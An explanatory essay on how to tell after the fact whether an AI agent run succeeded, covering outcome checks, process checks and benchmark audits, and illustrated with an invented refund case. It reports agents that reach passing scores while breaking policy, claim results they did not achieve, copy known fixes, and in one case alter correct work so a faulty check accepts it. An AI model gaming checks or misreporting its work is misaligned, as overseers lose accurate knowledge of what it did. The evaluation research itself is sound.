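# Establishing after the fact whether a single AI agent run succeeded

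## What an agent run is and what it can mean for one to succeed

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, for example by searching a database, changing files or sending a payment. After the agent finishes a task, someone has to decide whether it succeeded. That person usually did not watch the agent work and must judge from what it left behind. This evidence can be incomplete or contradictory, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the agent succeeded, because they mean different things by success.

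*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can plan and act in complex environments to achieve goals with limited human input. A language model alone does not fit that definition because it only takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, prompts and a loop in which to act. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction until the agent stops.

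### From instruction to stop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and most agents work in much the same way. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the environment, such as the folder in which the agent is working. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. Some runs take a handful of steps, and others, as Kirgis and colleagues note, take thousands, sometimes with sub-agents working alongside the main one.

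A model can act on a database or a bank account only by producing requests, which other software may carry out, reject or fail to finish. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026), a system for assessing agents that alter stored data, includes an example from a simulated workplace. An agent acting for a user named alice tried to resolve a ticket but entered "audit" as the person resolving it. The simulated system rejected the request and changed nothing. The agent then sent a corrected request under alice's name, which went through. An evaluator who counted every request as a completed action would record a violation that never took effect, while one who looked only at the resolved ticket would miss the rejected attempt.

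The fact that a run has stopped also doesn't prove that the agent finished its task. In Codex, the last message hands control back to the user, and Bolin points out that it may be a follow-up question, while the main product of the work is often the code that the agent has changed on the user's machine. Other runs stop because they hit a limit. Anthropic's developer documentation describes an agent that repairs a login bug in three turns of tool calls and reports in a fourth that all three tests pass. With a cap of two turns, the run would have stopped before the repair and without a closing report. Anthropic also lists spending limits, retry limits and errors during execution among the ways a run can end.

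### What a run leaves behind

Four kinds of evidence can remain.

The trace is the recorded sequence of a run's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Many authors call it a trajectory or a transcript. It is the only one of the four that covers the run step by step from the agent's side.

A service-side log is a record kept by the system the agent acted on, such as a payment provider or a mail server. The agent's scaffold does not write this log, so a fault in the scaffold's recording need not affect it.

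The final state is the condition of files, databases and outside services when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message reads "Your flight has been booked", but the final state is whether the reservation exists in the database.

The agent's own account is what the agent says it did, in its closing message or elsewhere. The trace normally includes this account too, but its presence there shows only that the agent made the claim. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) test the account by comparing each action the agent claims to have taken with the tool calls it made.

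Cao and colleagues also sort an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and in their scheme only writing changes the stored data. Someone who has only the final state of that data therefore cannot tell which records the agent opened or what it told the customer.

The grader is the script, language model or person that issues the verdict. A grader can run an outcome check, which tests the final state or final answer regardless of how the agent reached it, or a process check, which tests the steps taken. Many graders do both. A sample refund task in Anthropic's guide includes an outcome check that the refund has gone through and process checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than 100. A language model separately assesses whether the agent showed empathy.

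Graders sometimes record a failed run as a success (a false pass) or a successful run as a failure (a false fail). It is not always clear whether a verdict is wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a simulated airline booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although Anthropic judged that the model had found a better solution for the customer.

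### An invented refund run

Each of the views described later has to account for the following invented case. A customer asks an online shop to refund 80 euros on one order. The shop's agent works on the request and reports success. The shop's database shows one refund of 80 euros. The trace shows that the agent also opened another customer's record and skipped a confirmation that the shop's rules require before a refund. The payment provider's own log is missing two minutes around the time of the refund.

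All four kinds of evidence are present here, but one has a gap. The gap matters because the shop's database records what the shop believes it has paid, while the payment provider moves the money. Gao begins *AgentEval* with similar doubts about a refund agent that reports success, asking whether the money moved exactly once and whether the agent changed only the order it was authorised to change.

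### The questions inside "did it succeed?"

Someone who asks whether the refund run succeeded may be asking any of several things, and the answers can differ.

Whether the claimed result occurred is a question of fact about the world after the run. The agent claims to have issued a refund, and the database entry supports the claim. The provider's log could have confirmed that 80 euros left the shop's account exactly once, but it has a gap where the payment should appear.

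*Did the result meet every requirement?* An agent can produce a real result that meets only part of the request, so a run can succeed at one requirement and fail the task as a whole. Gao studied 192 runs on retail tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow a written company policy. The agent carried out the requested return correctly in 187 runs, but the benchmark's own grader, which checks the whole task, passed only 177. In the other ten, the agent completed the return but failed at something else. In one of them, it returned a thermostat but never made the change the customer wanted to a separate order for a mouse.

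*Were the means permitted?* *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline agent on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, cancelling two duplicate bookings for a customer with seven reservations. The run earns the full score of 1.0 because the benchmark compares only the final database and the agent's final communication with a reference. An agent that broke the required procedure could earn the same score. Cao and colleagues call such results corrupt successes. In their tests of three models on τ-bench, between 27 and 78 per cent of the reported successes included at least one violation. They defined violations broadly, counting false statements to the customer as well as forbidden actions, and a language model judged the runs. In the refund run, the opened record and the skipped confirmation both fall under this question.

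The line between requirements and permitted means depends on how the task is written. Gao puts both into a "task contract", which lists permissions and required interactions alongside the goal. If a shop writes "refund the order after the customer confirms", confirmation is part of the task. If it writes only "refund the order" and keeps the confirmation rule in a staff manual, an agent that skips confirmation seems to have completed the task but broken a rule of conduct.

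An agent can succeed by finding the answer instead of doing the task, a problem that arises mostly in tests. Kirgis and colleagues mention programming agents that appear to fix a bug but have copied the repair from the project's later history. Luo and Peng (2026) call this issue success provenance and measure it experimentally in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*. They gave agents built on three language models 135 questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages. Each agent answered each question under three conditions: with only the authorised sources, with a planted statement of the correct answer, and with the same statement containing a wrong answer. Agents succeeded more often with the correct plant than with the wrong one, by 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points depending on the model. Their success therefore depended on which answer was planted, but the comparison cannot show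 how much of the difference came from the correct answer helping and how much from the wrong answer hurting.

The result is also an average, and Luo and Peng say that their comparison does not identify what caused success in any individual run. They can pick out suspicious runs, in which the agent failed without the planted answer, succeeded with it and saw it before answering, but they treat these as cases to study, not as proof that the planted answer caused the success. Copying is hardly a concern in the refund run, since there is no answer for the agent to copy.

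*May the agent go on?* Unlike the other questions, this one concerns the future. Authorisation to continue is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that an agent may go on operating after a run has been reviewed. The verdict on the run does not settle that decision. The shop could accept the refund and still suspend an agent that opens strangers' records. A failing verdict does not settle it either, because failures differ in risk. Kirgis and colleagues observe that a programming agent that fails through a small syntax error poses a very different risk from one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code, even though a pass-or-fail grade treats the two alike.

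### One run and a benchmark score

Much of the research on whether agents succeed concerns benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a grader attached. A benchmark score summarises many runs, typically as the share that passed. Kirgis and colleagues describe its purpose as predicting how an agent will behave in practice, which is more than recording whether one run succeeded. The customer who wants her 80 euros needs to know only about the run that handled her refund. A high score means that agents of this kind usually get refunds right, which gives her some reason for confidence, but she cannot use it to establish what happened to her money.

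A score can also stay the same while the results of individual runs change. Gao tested an agent built on a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same return tasks with two wordings of the instruction. The agent succeeded in 31 of 32 runs under each wording, but each failed run's counterpart under the other wording succeeded, so two individual verdicts reversed. The wording may not have caused these reversals, because the agent and the simulated customer both behave somewhat randomly.

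Benchmark runs are also easier to judge than live ones, because a benchmark's designers write down the criteria in advance and can inspect every table in the simulated world they build. Live runs often have no reference answer, and Anthropic's guide lists the lack of ground truth for grading as a weakness of monitoring live systems. A pass on a benchmark may still need checking, though. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes, and that flaws in the design of such tests can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100 per cent in relative terms.

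### Five views of what settles the question

On one view, a run succeeded if it left the files, databases and services as the task required. On another, a correct result does not count as a success if the agent reached it by steps it was not allowed to take. On a third, the person who asked for the work decides whether the run succeeded by judging the result. A statistical view treats a single run only as evidence of how often the agent succeeds at tasks of that kind. On a fifth view, a verdict may claim only what the available evidence establishes and must otherwise be "undetermined". *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* similarly adds "Unknown" to pass and fail.

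## The view that the final state decides

The most direct way to find out whether an agent did its job is to look at what it changed. On the view that the final state decides, nothing else about the run counts towards the verdict. For example, if an agent was asked to refund a customer 80 euros, the run succeeded if she got the money back exactly once.

One argument for judging a run by its final state is that the grader can ignore what the agent claims and which route it took. Writing "refund issued" doesn't help an agent pass, because an outcome check looks for the refund itself. An agent can make the same change to a spreadsheet through a menu, a keyboard shortcut or a short script, and a grader that compared its steps with a model solution would fail working routes that nobody had foreseen. An outcome check can also be a program, so anyone with the program and a saved copy of the final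 state can rerun the check and should get the same answer. Someone who disputes the verdict can point to the condition in the program that is wrong, whereas it is much harder to locate an error in a reader's overall impression of a long trace.

### What the check compares

The final state alone can mislead. A shop's database may show a refund of 80 euros after the run, but that refund could date from last week, and the agent may have done nothing. A careful check therefore compares a snapshot from before the run with one from after it.

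*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks of this kind, built on copies of four web services, including the project tracker Linear and the file store Box. The verdict is V(q, O(S⁰), O(S¹)), where V is the checking program, q is the instruction, S⁰ and S¹ are the states before and after the run, and O gives the parts of those states that V can read through the service's ordinary interface. V returns Pass, Fail or Unknown.

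In one task, an agent manages a community garden's list of plots. It must create a tracking entry with a given description, assign plot A7 to Ines and mark it active, assign plot B3 to Rashida while keeping its initial status, and mark plot C1 dormant with nobody assigned. Most of these conditions can be checked using only the snapshot taken after the run. Checking B3's status also requires the snapshot from before the run, because the status should be the same in both. A check can also forbid changes that the instruction doesn't mention, for example by requiring that every other plot stay as it was.

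In programming tasks, a test suite usually takes the place of the database query. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this process for SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real fault reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the repair, but never sees the tests. Its change has to pass two sets of them. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The second passes on the old code and must still pass afterwards, to guard against a repair that breaks something else.

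### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the clearest example of an outcome check. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. When a run produces a Lean proof, the final state is a file, and whether it passes doesn't depend on who wrote it or how many false starts came before it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presents results on ten long-standing problems by an internal version of its model Astra, each with a Lean proof.

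A larger release in October shows what the check adds. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two relied on it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three came from a group of results without Lean proofs. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

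However, Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0, so a claim about differences can change meaning if the translator uses natural numbers where the original meant integers. A valid proof of the changed claim would leave the task undone. Such mistakes do occur. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists a version of miniF2F, a widely used set of formal mathematics problems, that includes corrections to the formal statements.

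A person still has to compare the statement with the conjecture, but this is far less work than checking the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that OpenAI's August release lists twelve main results by their exact names in Lean, so a reader checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. If the task was to settle an open question, someone must also establish that nobody had settled it before, and the file contains no evidence about that.

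### How often scripts fail good work

Few of the tasks people give to agents have a formal statement. The usual check is a script written for one task, and its author has to guess what a correct result will look like. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these guesses are wrong for agents that operate websites and desktop programs through the screen.

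Researchers collected 150 published runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, covering a range of agents and applications. Two language models read all 150 records, including the screenshots, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them. The reviewers did not always agree, but each run ended with one of four labels: a genuine failure, a false fail, a broken task that no agent could have completed as it stood, or a case that the record left unclear.

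| Benchmark | What its check inspects | Runs | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | final state of a virtual computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | answer text, web address and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | the same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | records and fields in an office database | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
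| AssistantBench | answer compared with a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Of the recorded failures, 15.3 per cent were wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0). False fails made up 10.7 per cent of the sample and broken tasks 4.7 per cent. In one false fail, a WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, and the script rejected its answer. In OSWorld, the scripts mostly missed valid solutions that their authors had not anticipated. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual computer that had no battery.

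When the question is whether a single run succeeded, broken tasks differ from false fails because the agent did not achieve the result. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant met an error on one search engine and a test meant to block bots on another. Counting this against the agent's ability is unfair, and Dong and colleagues rightly call the verdict wrong in that sense, but the user still did not get a restaurant. The false fails, at 10.7 per cent, are therefore the main concern for someone who asks only whether the run achieved its result.

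The two benchmarks at 21.7 per cent also have different faults. WebArena's errors all came from how it matched answers, and AssistantBench's all came from changes on the live web. WorkArena may have done well because its tasks end in definite database entries, which leave a script little to interpret, but the samples are too small to be confident of this. A script that wrongly failed one run in ten would still make no errors in a sample of 24 about one time in twelve.

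These figures apply only to recorded failures. If an agent fails 40 tasks out of 100 and 10.7 per cent of those failures are false, about four runs should have been recorded as successes. Dong and colleagues sampled no runs that a benchmark had recorded as successes, so the audit provides no estimate of how often a script passes a bad result.

### Defective tests in programming benchmarks

OpenAI's two 2026 audits examined the tasks themselves, and the second gives some evidence about false passes. The audits' percentages are easy to misread because they refer to different sets of tasks.

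The first audit, in February, covered SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had already screened for faults. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 per cent), or about 16 per cent of the full 500. The other 362 problems may also contain defects, but these are probably less common because o3 solved those problems consistently.

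The most common defect, found in 35.5 per cent of the 138 problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. In a problem from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so an agent that fixes the fault with a differently named function fails at the import, before the tests check the fix. A further 18.8 per cent had tests for behaviour missing from the description. One problem from the mathematics library sympy describes a single fault, but its tests come from a repair of three. OpenAI saw models fix the described fault correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

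OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but by July it had audited the benchmark and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 tasks in the public part of the benchmark. An automatic filter marked 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated those tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 to be broken (27.4 per cent of the 731). Experienced engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 to be broken (34.1 per cent of the 731). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not marked. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. This lower range does not count overly lenient tests, because they do not make a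 task unsolvable.

Lenient tests produce false passes. The engineers named them as the main defect in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agent-led review in only 4.1 per cent, the largest difference OpenAI found between the two reviews. One likely reason is that a missing test is hard to notice. Somebody may look into a run that failed because a test was too strict, but nobody has a reason to open a run that passed.

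The scores suggest that agents pass many defective tasks. The best models reached 80.3 per cent on the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 34.1 per cent of tasks are broken, only 65.9 per cent are sound, so a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4 per cent of the benchmark. The agent-led figure gives a minimum of 7.7 per cent. Some of these passes may be incomplete repairs that met a lenient test. In others, the agent may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement. OpenAI describes such a case from the older benchmark, where the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter of that name.

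On this view, an agent that repairs code by recalling or copying an existing fix has still succeeded if the code now works. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Such copying is a good reason to drop a test meant to measure skill, but it matters less to a software owner who wanted the fault fixed. However, a change can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers.

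### Checks written by language models

Writing a separate check for every task takes a lot of work, and language models can now do much of it. However, the programs they write may test only for the answer that was correct at the time, rather than for the requirement itself. Ning and colleagues tested this with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, called Flash and Pro. Each model wrote two checking programs for each of 48 tasks. The researchers then froze the programs and changed the starting data so that the same instruction required a different result. They gave each program a mixture of correct and incorrect final states, including one in which an agent had repeated a decision that was right only for the old data. Of the 96 programs each model wrote, 82 of Flash's and 79 of Pro's judged every case correctly.

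The garden task shows how the others failed. A line in one of Pro's programs required plot B3 to be "active", because the plot was active when the model wrote the program. When B3 started out dormant, the program rejected runs that correctly left it dormant and accepted a run that wrongly made it active. Pro's other program for the same task read the required status from the first snapshot and judged every case correctly.

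Ning and colleagues also compared such programs with a language model that inspected the two snapshots afresh each time. One comparison, which used Flash for both methods, covered 36 correct final states and 99 with deliberately introduced faults. The programs wrongly accepted 3.5 per cent of the faulty states, against 31.7 per cent for the fresh inspections, but recognised only 77.8 per cent of the correct states, against 98.6 per cent. On final states that agents had reached themselves, the fresh inspections were more accurate, scoring 99.0 per cent when accuracy on correct and incorrect states was averaged, against 92.1 per cent for the programs. So a program seems to be the safer choice when accepting a bad result would be harmful, and a fresh inspection when valid results take many forms. Programs are also quicker, typically taking 0.58 seconds per check against 20.69.

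False fails can cause damage if someone acts on them. In a further experiment, the agent received a notice whenever the program rejected its work, and could then continue. In one run, the agent had correctly assigned some issues to the current Backend team, but the program still checked for a team that had previously held that name. After the notice, the agent moved two issues to the old team, and the program accepted the result. Similarly, a shop that reran an agent after a false fail could refund the same customer twice.

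### Conditions that the author left out

Most of these errors occur because a check covers only what its author thought of. It fails valid solutions the author did not foresee and passes runs that cause unforeseen kinds of damage. Critics say this undermines the view's claim to objectivity, because the check compares the run with one person's incomplete description of the task rather than with what the task required, and rerunning the check repeats the same omissions.

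Defenders can answer that the owner of a faulty check can correct it and, if the snapshots still exist, judge the same run again without relying on the agent's or anyone else's memory. Ning and colleagues examined 149 cases in which 22 programs had rejected correct work. In 109 of them, the cause was an ordinary programming mistake in how a program represented or identified an item. Editing the programs corrected all 149 verdicts. The researchers also tested the edited programs on 18 faulty states to see whether they had become too lenient, and the programs rejected all 18. This evidence is encouraging but modest, because the researchers had the 149 cases available when they made the edits, and four of the programs had no faulty state to be tested on.

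A check's author can also widen it by comparing the entire database before and after the run and rejecting every change outside a short list. This catches damage that nobody predicted, but it also causes more false fails. Nine of the 149 wrong rejections came from programs that required the agent to preserve something the instruction had not asked it to preserve. Dong and colleagues recommend that a check test exactly what the task states, and that its author try it on valid and invalid results before relying on it.

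This reply works for omissions that someone discovers, but the final state seldom reveals them. Dong and colleagues found their 16 false fails by reading what the agents had done. Without the screenshots, one of their two language-model reviewers found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. A defender of this view can accept these results and say that the trace is useful for testing the check, while the verdict still depends on the final state alone.

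Some requirements can't be checked from the final state, however much of it the check covers. For example, an agent can read a confidential file without changing any stored data. If the system records each access, the check can include that record, but then the final state contains part of the run's history, which brings this view closer to the opposing one. Without such a record, a defender of this view has to say that the run succeeded even though the agent did something wrong by reading the file.

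### The verdict on the refund run

Judging by the shop's database, the refund run succeeded. The order shows one refund of 80 euros, and if a snapshot from before the run shows none, the refund appeared during the run. The agent opened another customer's record, but this does not affect the verdict if the record is unchanged. The skipped confirmation does not affect it either, unless the shop stores confirmations in the database and the task required one.

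The final state also includes outside services, however, since the customer wants the money in her account. The two minutes missing from the payment provider's log matter less here because, on this view, only the condition at the end counts. If the provider keeps a list of refunds or a balance apart from the log, the shop can check that instead. One refund of 80 euros to the right customer means that the run succeeded, whatever happened in those two minutes. If there is no refund, or if there are two, the run failed even though the shop's database looks correct. A shop that cannot get this information from the provider can confirm only that its own records are in order, which is just part of the final state.

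## The view that the course of the run decides

A shop that requires customers to confirm a refund wants its agent to ask every time, even when the customer would have agreed anyway. On the view that the course of the run decides, following such rules is part of the job. The agent must reach the right result by acceptable steps, so a grader needs the trace as well as the final state.

Kirgis and colleagues write, "Benchmarks tell us what the agent achieved; only logs reveal how and why." By logs they mean records of everything the agent received, each step it took, what it submitted, and the grader's instructions and decision. They argue that without logs, a pass or a fail can mislead in three ways.

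A score can misstate what the agent is able to do, which is a threat to internal validity. Researchers raised agents' performance on a cybersecurity test by 10 per cent just by installing missing software packages, so some of the earlier failures had little to do with the agents' skill. A score can also measure ability correctly but fail to predict how the agent will do in real use, which is a threat to external validity. Web agents keep getting stuck on pop-ups and on tests meant to block bots, even as they improve in other ways. A good result can also hide unsafe conduct. An analysis of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops found policy violations in nearly 40 per cent of successful tasks.

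Critics answer that an agent which succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still succeeded, and has shown what it can do. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark has to predict future behaviour, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the task or the scaffold. This is a good reply about benchmarks, but it doesn't help someone who is judging one live refund and isn't predicting anything. For a single run, the view has to rely on the argument about conduct, which is that some steps do harm or break a rule whatever state they leave behind.

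### The τ-bench airline study

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for analysing logs. The analyst first decides which of the three threats to investigate, because this determines which mistakes matter most. Someone looking for deleted databases, for example, can check every alarm by hand but must not miss a deletion. The analyst then confirms that the log contains the information needed to answer the question. Judging whether an agent disobeyed its instructions, for instance, requires all of those instructions. Next, the analyst writes a rubric for labelling the behaviour and compares its labels with human judgements on runs that were not used to write it. Finally, the analyst counts how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. If nearly all the cheating occurs in failed runs, it has hardly inflated the score.

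They tried this on the airline part of τ-bench, using runs by agents built on 13 models. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5 per cent of the time and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, which suggested that the tasks themselves might be faulty. Two language models read the logs alongside the reference answers and judged whether the runs should have passed. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

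They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. In several of the nine policy conflicts, the reference answer required a cancellation that the policy did not allow, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed the task.

When the researchers dropped the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 (the estimated chance that an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task) rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6 per cent on the discarded tasks, so removing them was bound to raise the average. The reason for removing them came from the logs. A separate manual review by a team at Amazon reached the same conclusion on 41 of the 50 tasks and disagreed on the other nine.

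The study also tested whether agents with similar scores behave alike under pressure. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. A language model counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo agents had roughly the same pass^5, but the GPT-4 Turbo agent was about four times as likely to give in.

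### How process checks work

The simplest process checks look for a single event. For a required step, a grader can search the trace for the customer's confirmation and check that it comes before the refund request. For a forbidden action, it can search for tool calls that the policy rules out.

Cao and colleagues extend this to what the agent says. Their four integrity checks ask whether the agent's actions complied with the policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it did what it claimed to have done, and whether the data it reported matched the data it had retrieved. Two further checks ask whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the grader multiplies them all by the benchmark's own result U, which is also 1 or 0:

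U′ = U × I(policy compliance) × I(policy statements) × I(claimed actions) × I(reported data) × I(wishes) × I(questions)

A single zero makes the product zero, so excellent work elsewhere cannot make up for one violation. On τ-bench's retail tasks, this rule cut GPT-5's success rate from 79 to 58 per cent and Mistral Large 3's from 68 to 16 per cent. A language model applied the checks, but the researchers also read all 131 airline runs that had passed the benchmark and failed the checks, and confirmed real violations in about 94 to 95 per cent of them.

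Other checks concern the order of steps. A programmer would normally read the code, change it and then test the change. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) sorts each step of a programming run into exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on what came before, so opening a test file may count as exploration before the agent has changed anything and as verification afterwards. AgentLens then compares the run with a branching map of other runs that passed the same task. It lowers the score if the agent loops through the same steps, blindly repeats failed attempts or never tests its work.

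A grader can also mark every step. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, have a language model score each turn from 0 to 1 on four qualities: whether it serves the goal (g), whether it is efficient (e), whether it uses the available information (i) and whether it verifies results (v). The score for a turn is

s = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

and the process score is the average over all turns. Because g multiplies everything else, an efficient step towards the wrong goal earns little. A run counts as a reliable pass only if its process score is at least 0.60 and a separate task score, which covers the result, is at least 0.75.

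One run in the study, which Wu and colleagues call a lucky pass, had a perfect task score but a process score of only 0.38. From turn 5 to turn 12 the agent made irrelevant searches, and its score for how well it served the goal stayed around 0.3. It then found the answer by chance.

It's doubtful whether that run should count as a failure, since the agent delivered what the task required and there is no sign that it broke a rule. The low process score is a reason to doubt that the agent would succeed again, but that concerns future runs. The threshold of 0.60 is also demanding. The best of 20 models averaged 0.67 on the tasks without images or video, so even good agents must often fall below it. Process checks measure both whether an agent followed the rules and how well it worked, and breaking a rule is a much stronger reason than poor work to say that a run failed.

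### How often successful runs contain faults

The answer depends on what counts as a fault. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, collected 31,264 runs by OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on tasks from a standard test of tool use. Of these, 31,135 passed the outcome check. A language model then labelled 2,904 of the passing runs, or 9.3 per cent, as having a faulty process. It looked for five faults:

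- pressing on after clear signs that the task was beyond the agent's abilities
- changing data before resolving an important ambiguity
- committing to a conclusion on weak evidence
- writing to an outside system before checking enough
- ignoring errors and moving on to riskier actions

To test the labels, two people independently reviewed 300 runs. The model's labels matched the final human verdict on 280 of them (93.3 per cent). A grader that called every run sound would have matched on 275, because the human verdict was "faulty" for only 25 runs. The labels also depend on the procedure. When the same model labelled the runs again with a single prompt, it marked 14.8 per cent of the test set as faulty, counting only labels it gave with high confidence. The share in the human review was about 8 per cent. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate that about one in ten runs is faulty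 for these tasks.

Sahoo and colleagues reached a similar figure for programming, although they counted different faults. AgentLens classified 122 of 1,136 passing runs (10.7 per cent) as lucky, and the rate ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 per cent depending on the model. In 42 of the 122, the agent reached a working repair through repeated, disorganised attempts. In another 41, it seems to have made only a partial repair, which passed because the tests had gaps.

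Those 41 runs matter even to someone who thinks only the final state counts, because they are probably false passes and the traces give a reason to inspect them.

These figures don't cover runs in which the agent claims a result it did not achieve. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success and distinguishes it from corrupt success. An outcome check can catch a false success without using the trace.

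### Where the answer came from

Luo and Peng's experiment on success provenance has three conditions: CLEAN (only the authorised sources), GOLD (a planted correct answer) and SHAM (a planted wrong answer).

Comparing GOLD with CLEAN gives the total effect of making the answer available. However, an extra document might change an agent's behaviour whatever it contains. SHAM controls for this by keeping the same document and replacing only the answer. The table gives the success rates for four kinds of tool. The agents answered every question with each kind.

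| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

All three models did worse under SHAM than under CLEAN, so part of the gap probably exists because the wrong answer misled some agents. The gain from CLEAN to GOLD is smaller, at 11.3 to 18.0 points.

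Luo and Peng's warning about individual runs applies even to cases that look conclusive. When asked who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film, the agent answered wrongly under CLEAN, answered correctly under GOLD after reading the planted answer, and repeated the planted wrong name under SHAM. But the three conditions are separate runs, and a new document can change what an agent searches for next as well as what it answers. Judging a live run is harder still, because there is usually no matching run without the document.

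A further experiment shows how an innocent-looking trace can mislead. Luo and Peng split the answer between two documents, so that neither was enough on its own. Success was still higher under GOLD than under SHAM, by 11.8 points for the Llama model and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model. Their simple detector, which looked for one document that covered both the question and the agent's answer, had worked well when a single document held the answer. With the answer split, it gave runs that had probably used the planted documents lower scores than honest successes. The models were fairly small, and the questions came from a single set and were selected in a way that favoured short answers, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

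### Valid routes that nobody expected

Process checks can reject good work that their designers did not foresee, which is also the main fault of outcome checks. AgentLens classed 122 runs as lucky, but its own analysis attributed 15 of them to a valid alternative approach, so about one in eight of the runs it marked down may have been sound. Cao and colleagues likewise found τ-bench tasks whose definitions omit legitimate approaches.

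One reply is to compare a run with several successful runs instead of a single model solution. AgentLens does this, and it doesn't count behaviour as wasteful if it appears in one of those runs. But a new approach won't appear in any of them, however good it is. The successful runs can also include bad practices, because AgentLens accepts any run that passed the tests, even if it passed by luck.

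Wu and colleagues instead rely on the pattern of steps to distinguish an agent that is exploring, and changes its strategy as it learns, from one that is lost and keeps making irrelevant searches. The distinction seems reasonable, but the grader has to recognise which searches are irrelevant, and that is hardest when the agent takes an unfamiliar route.

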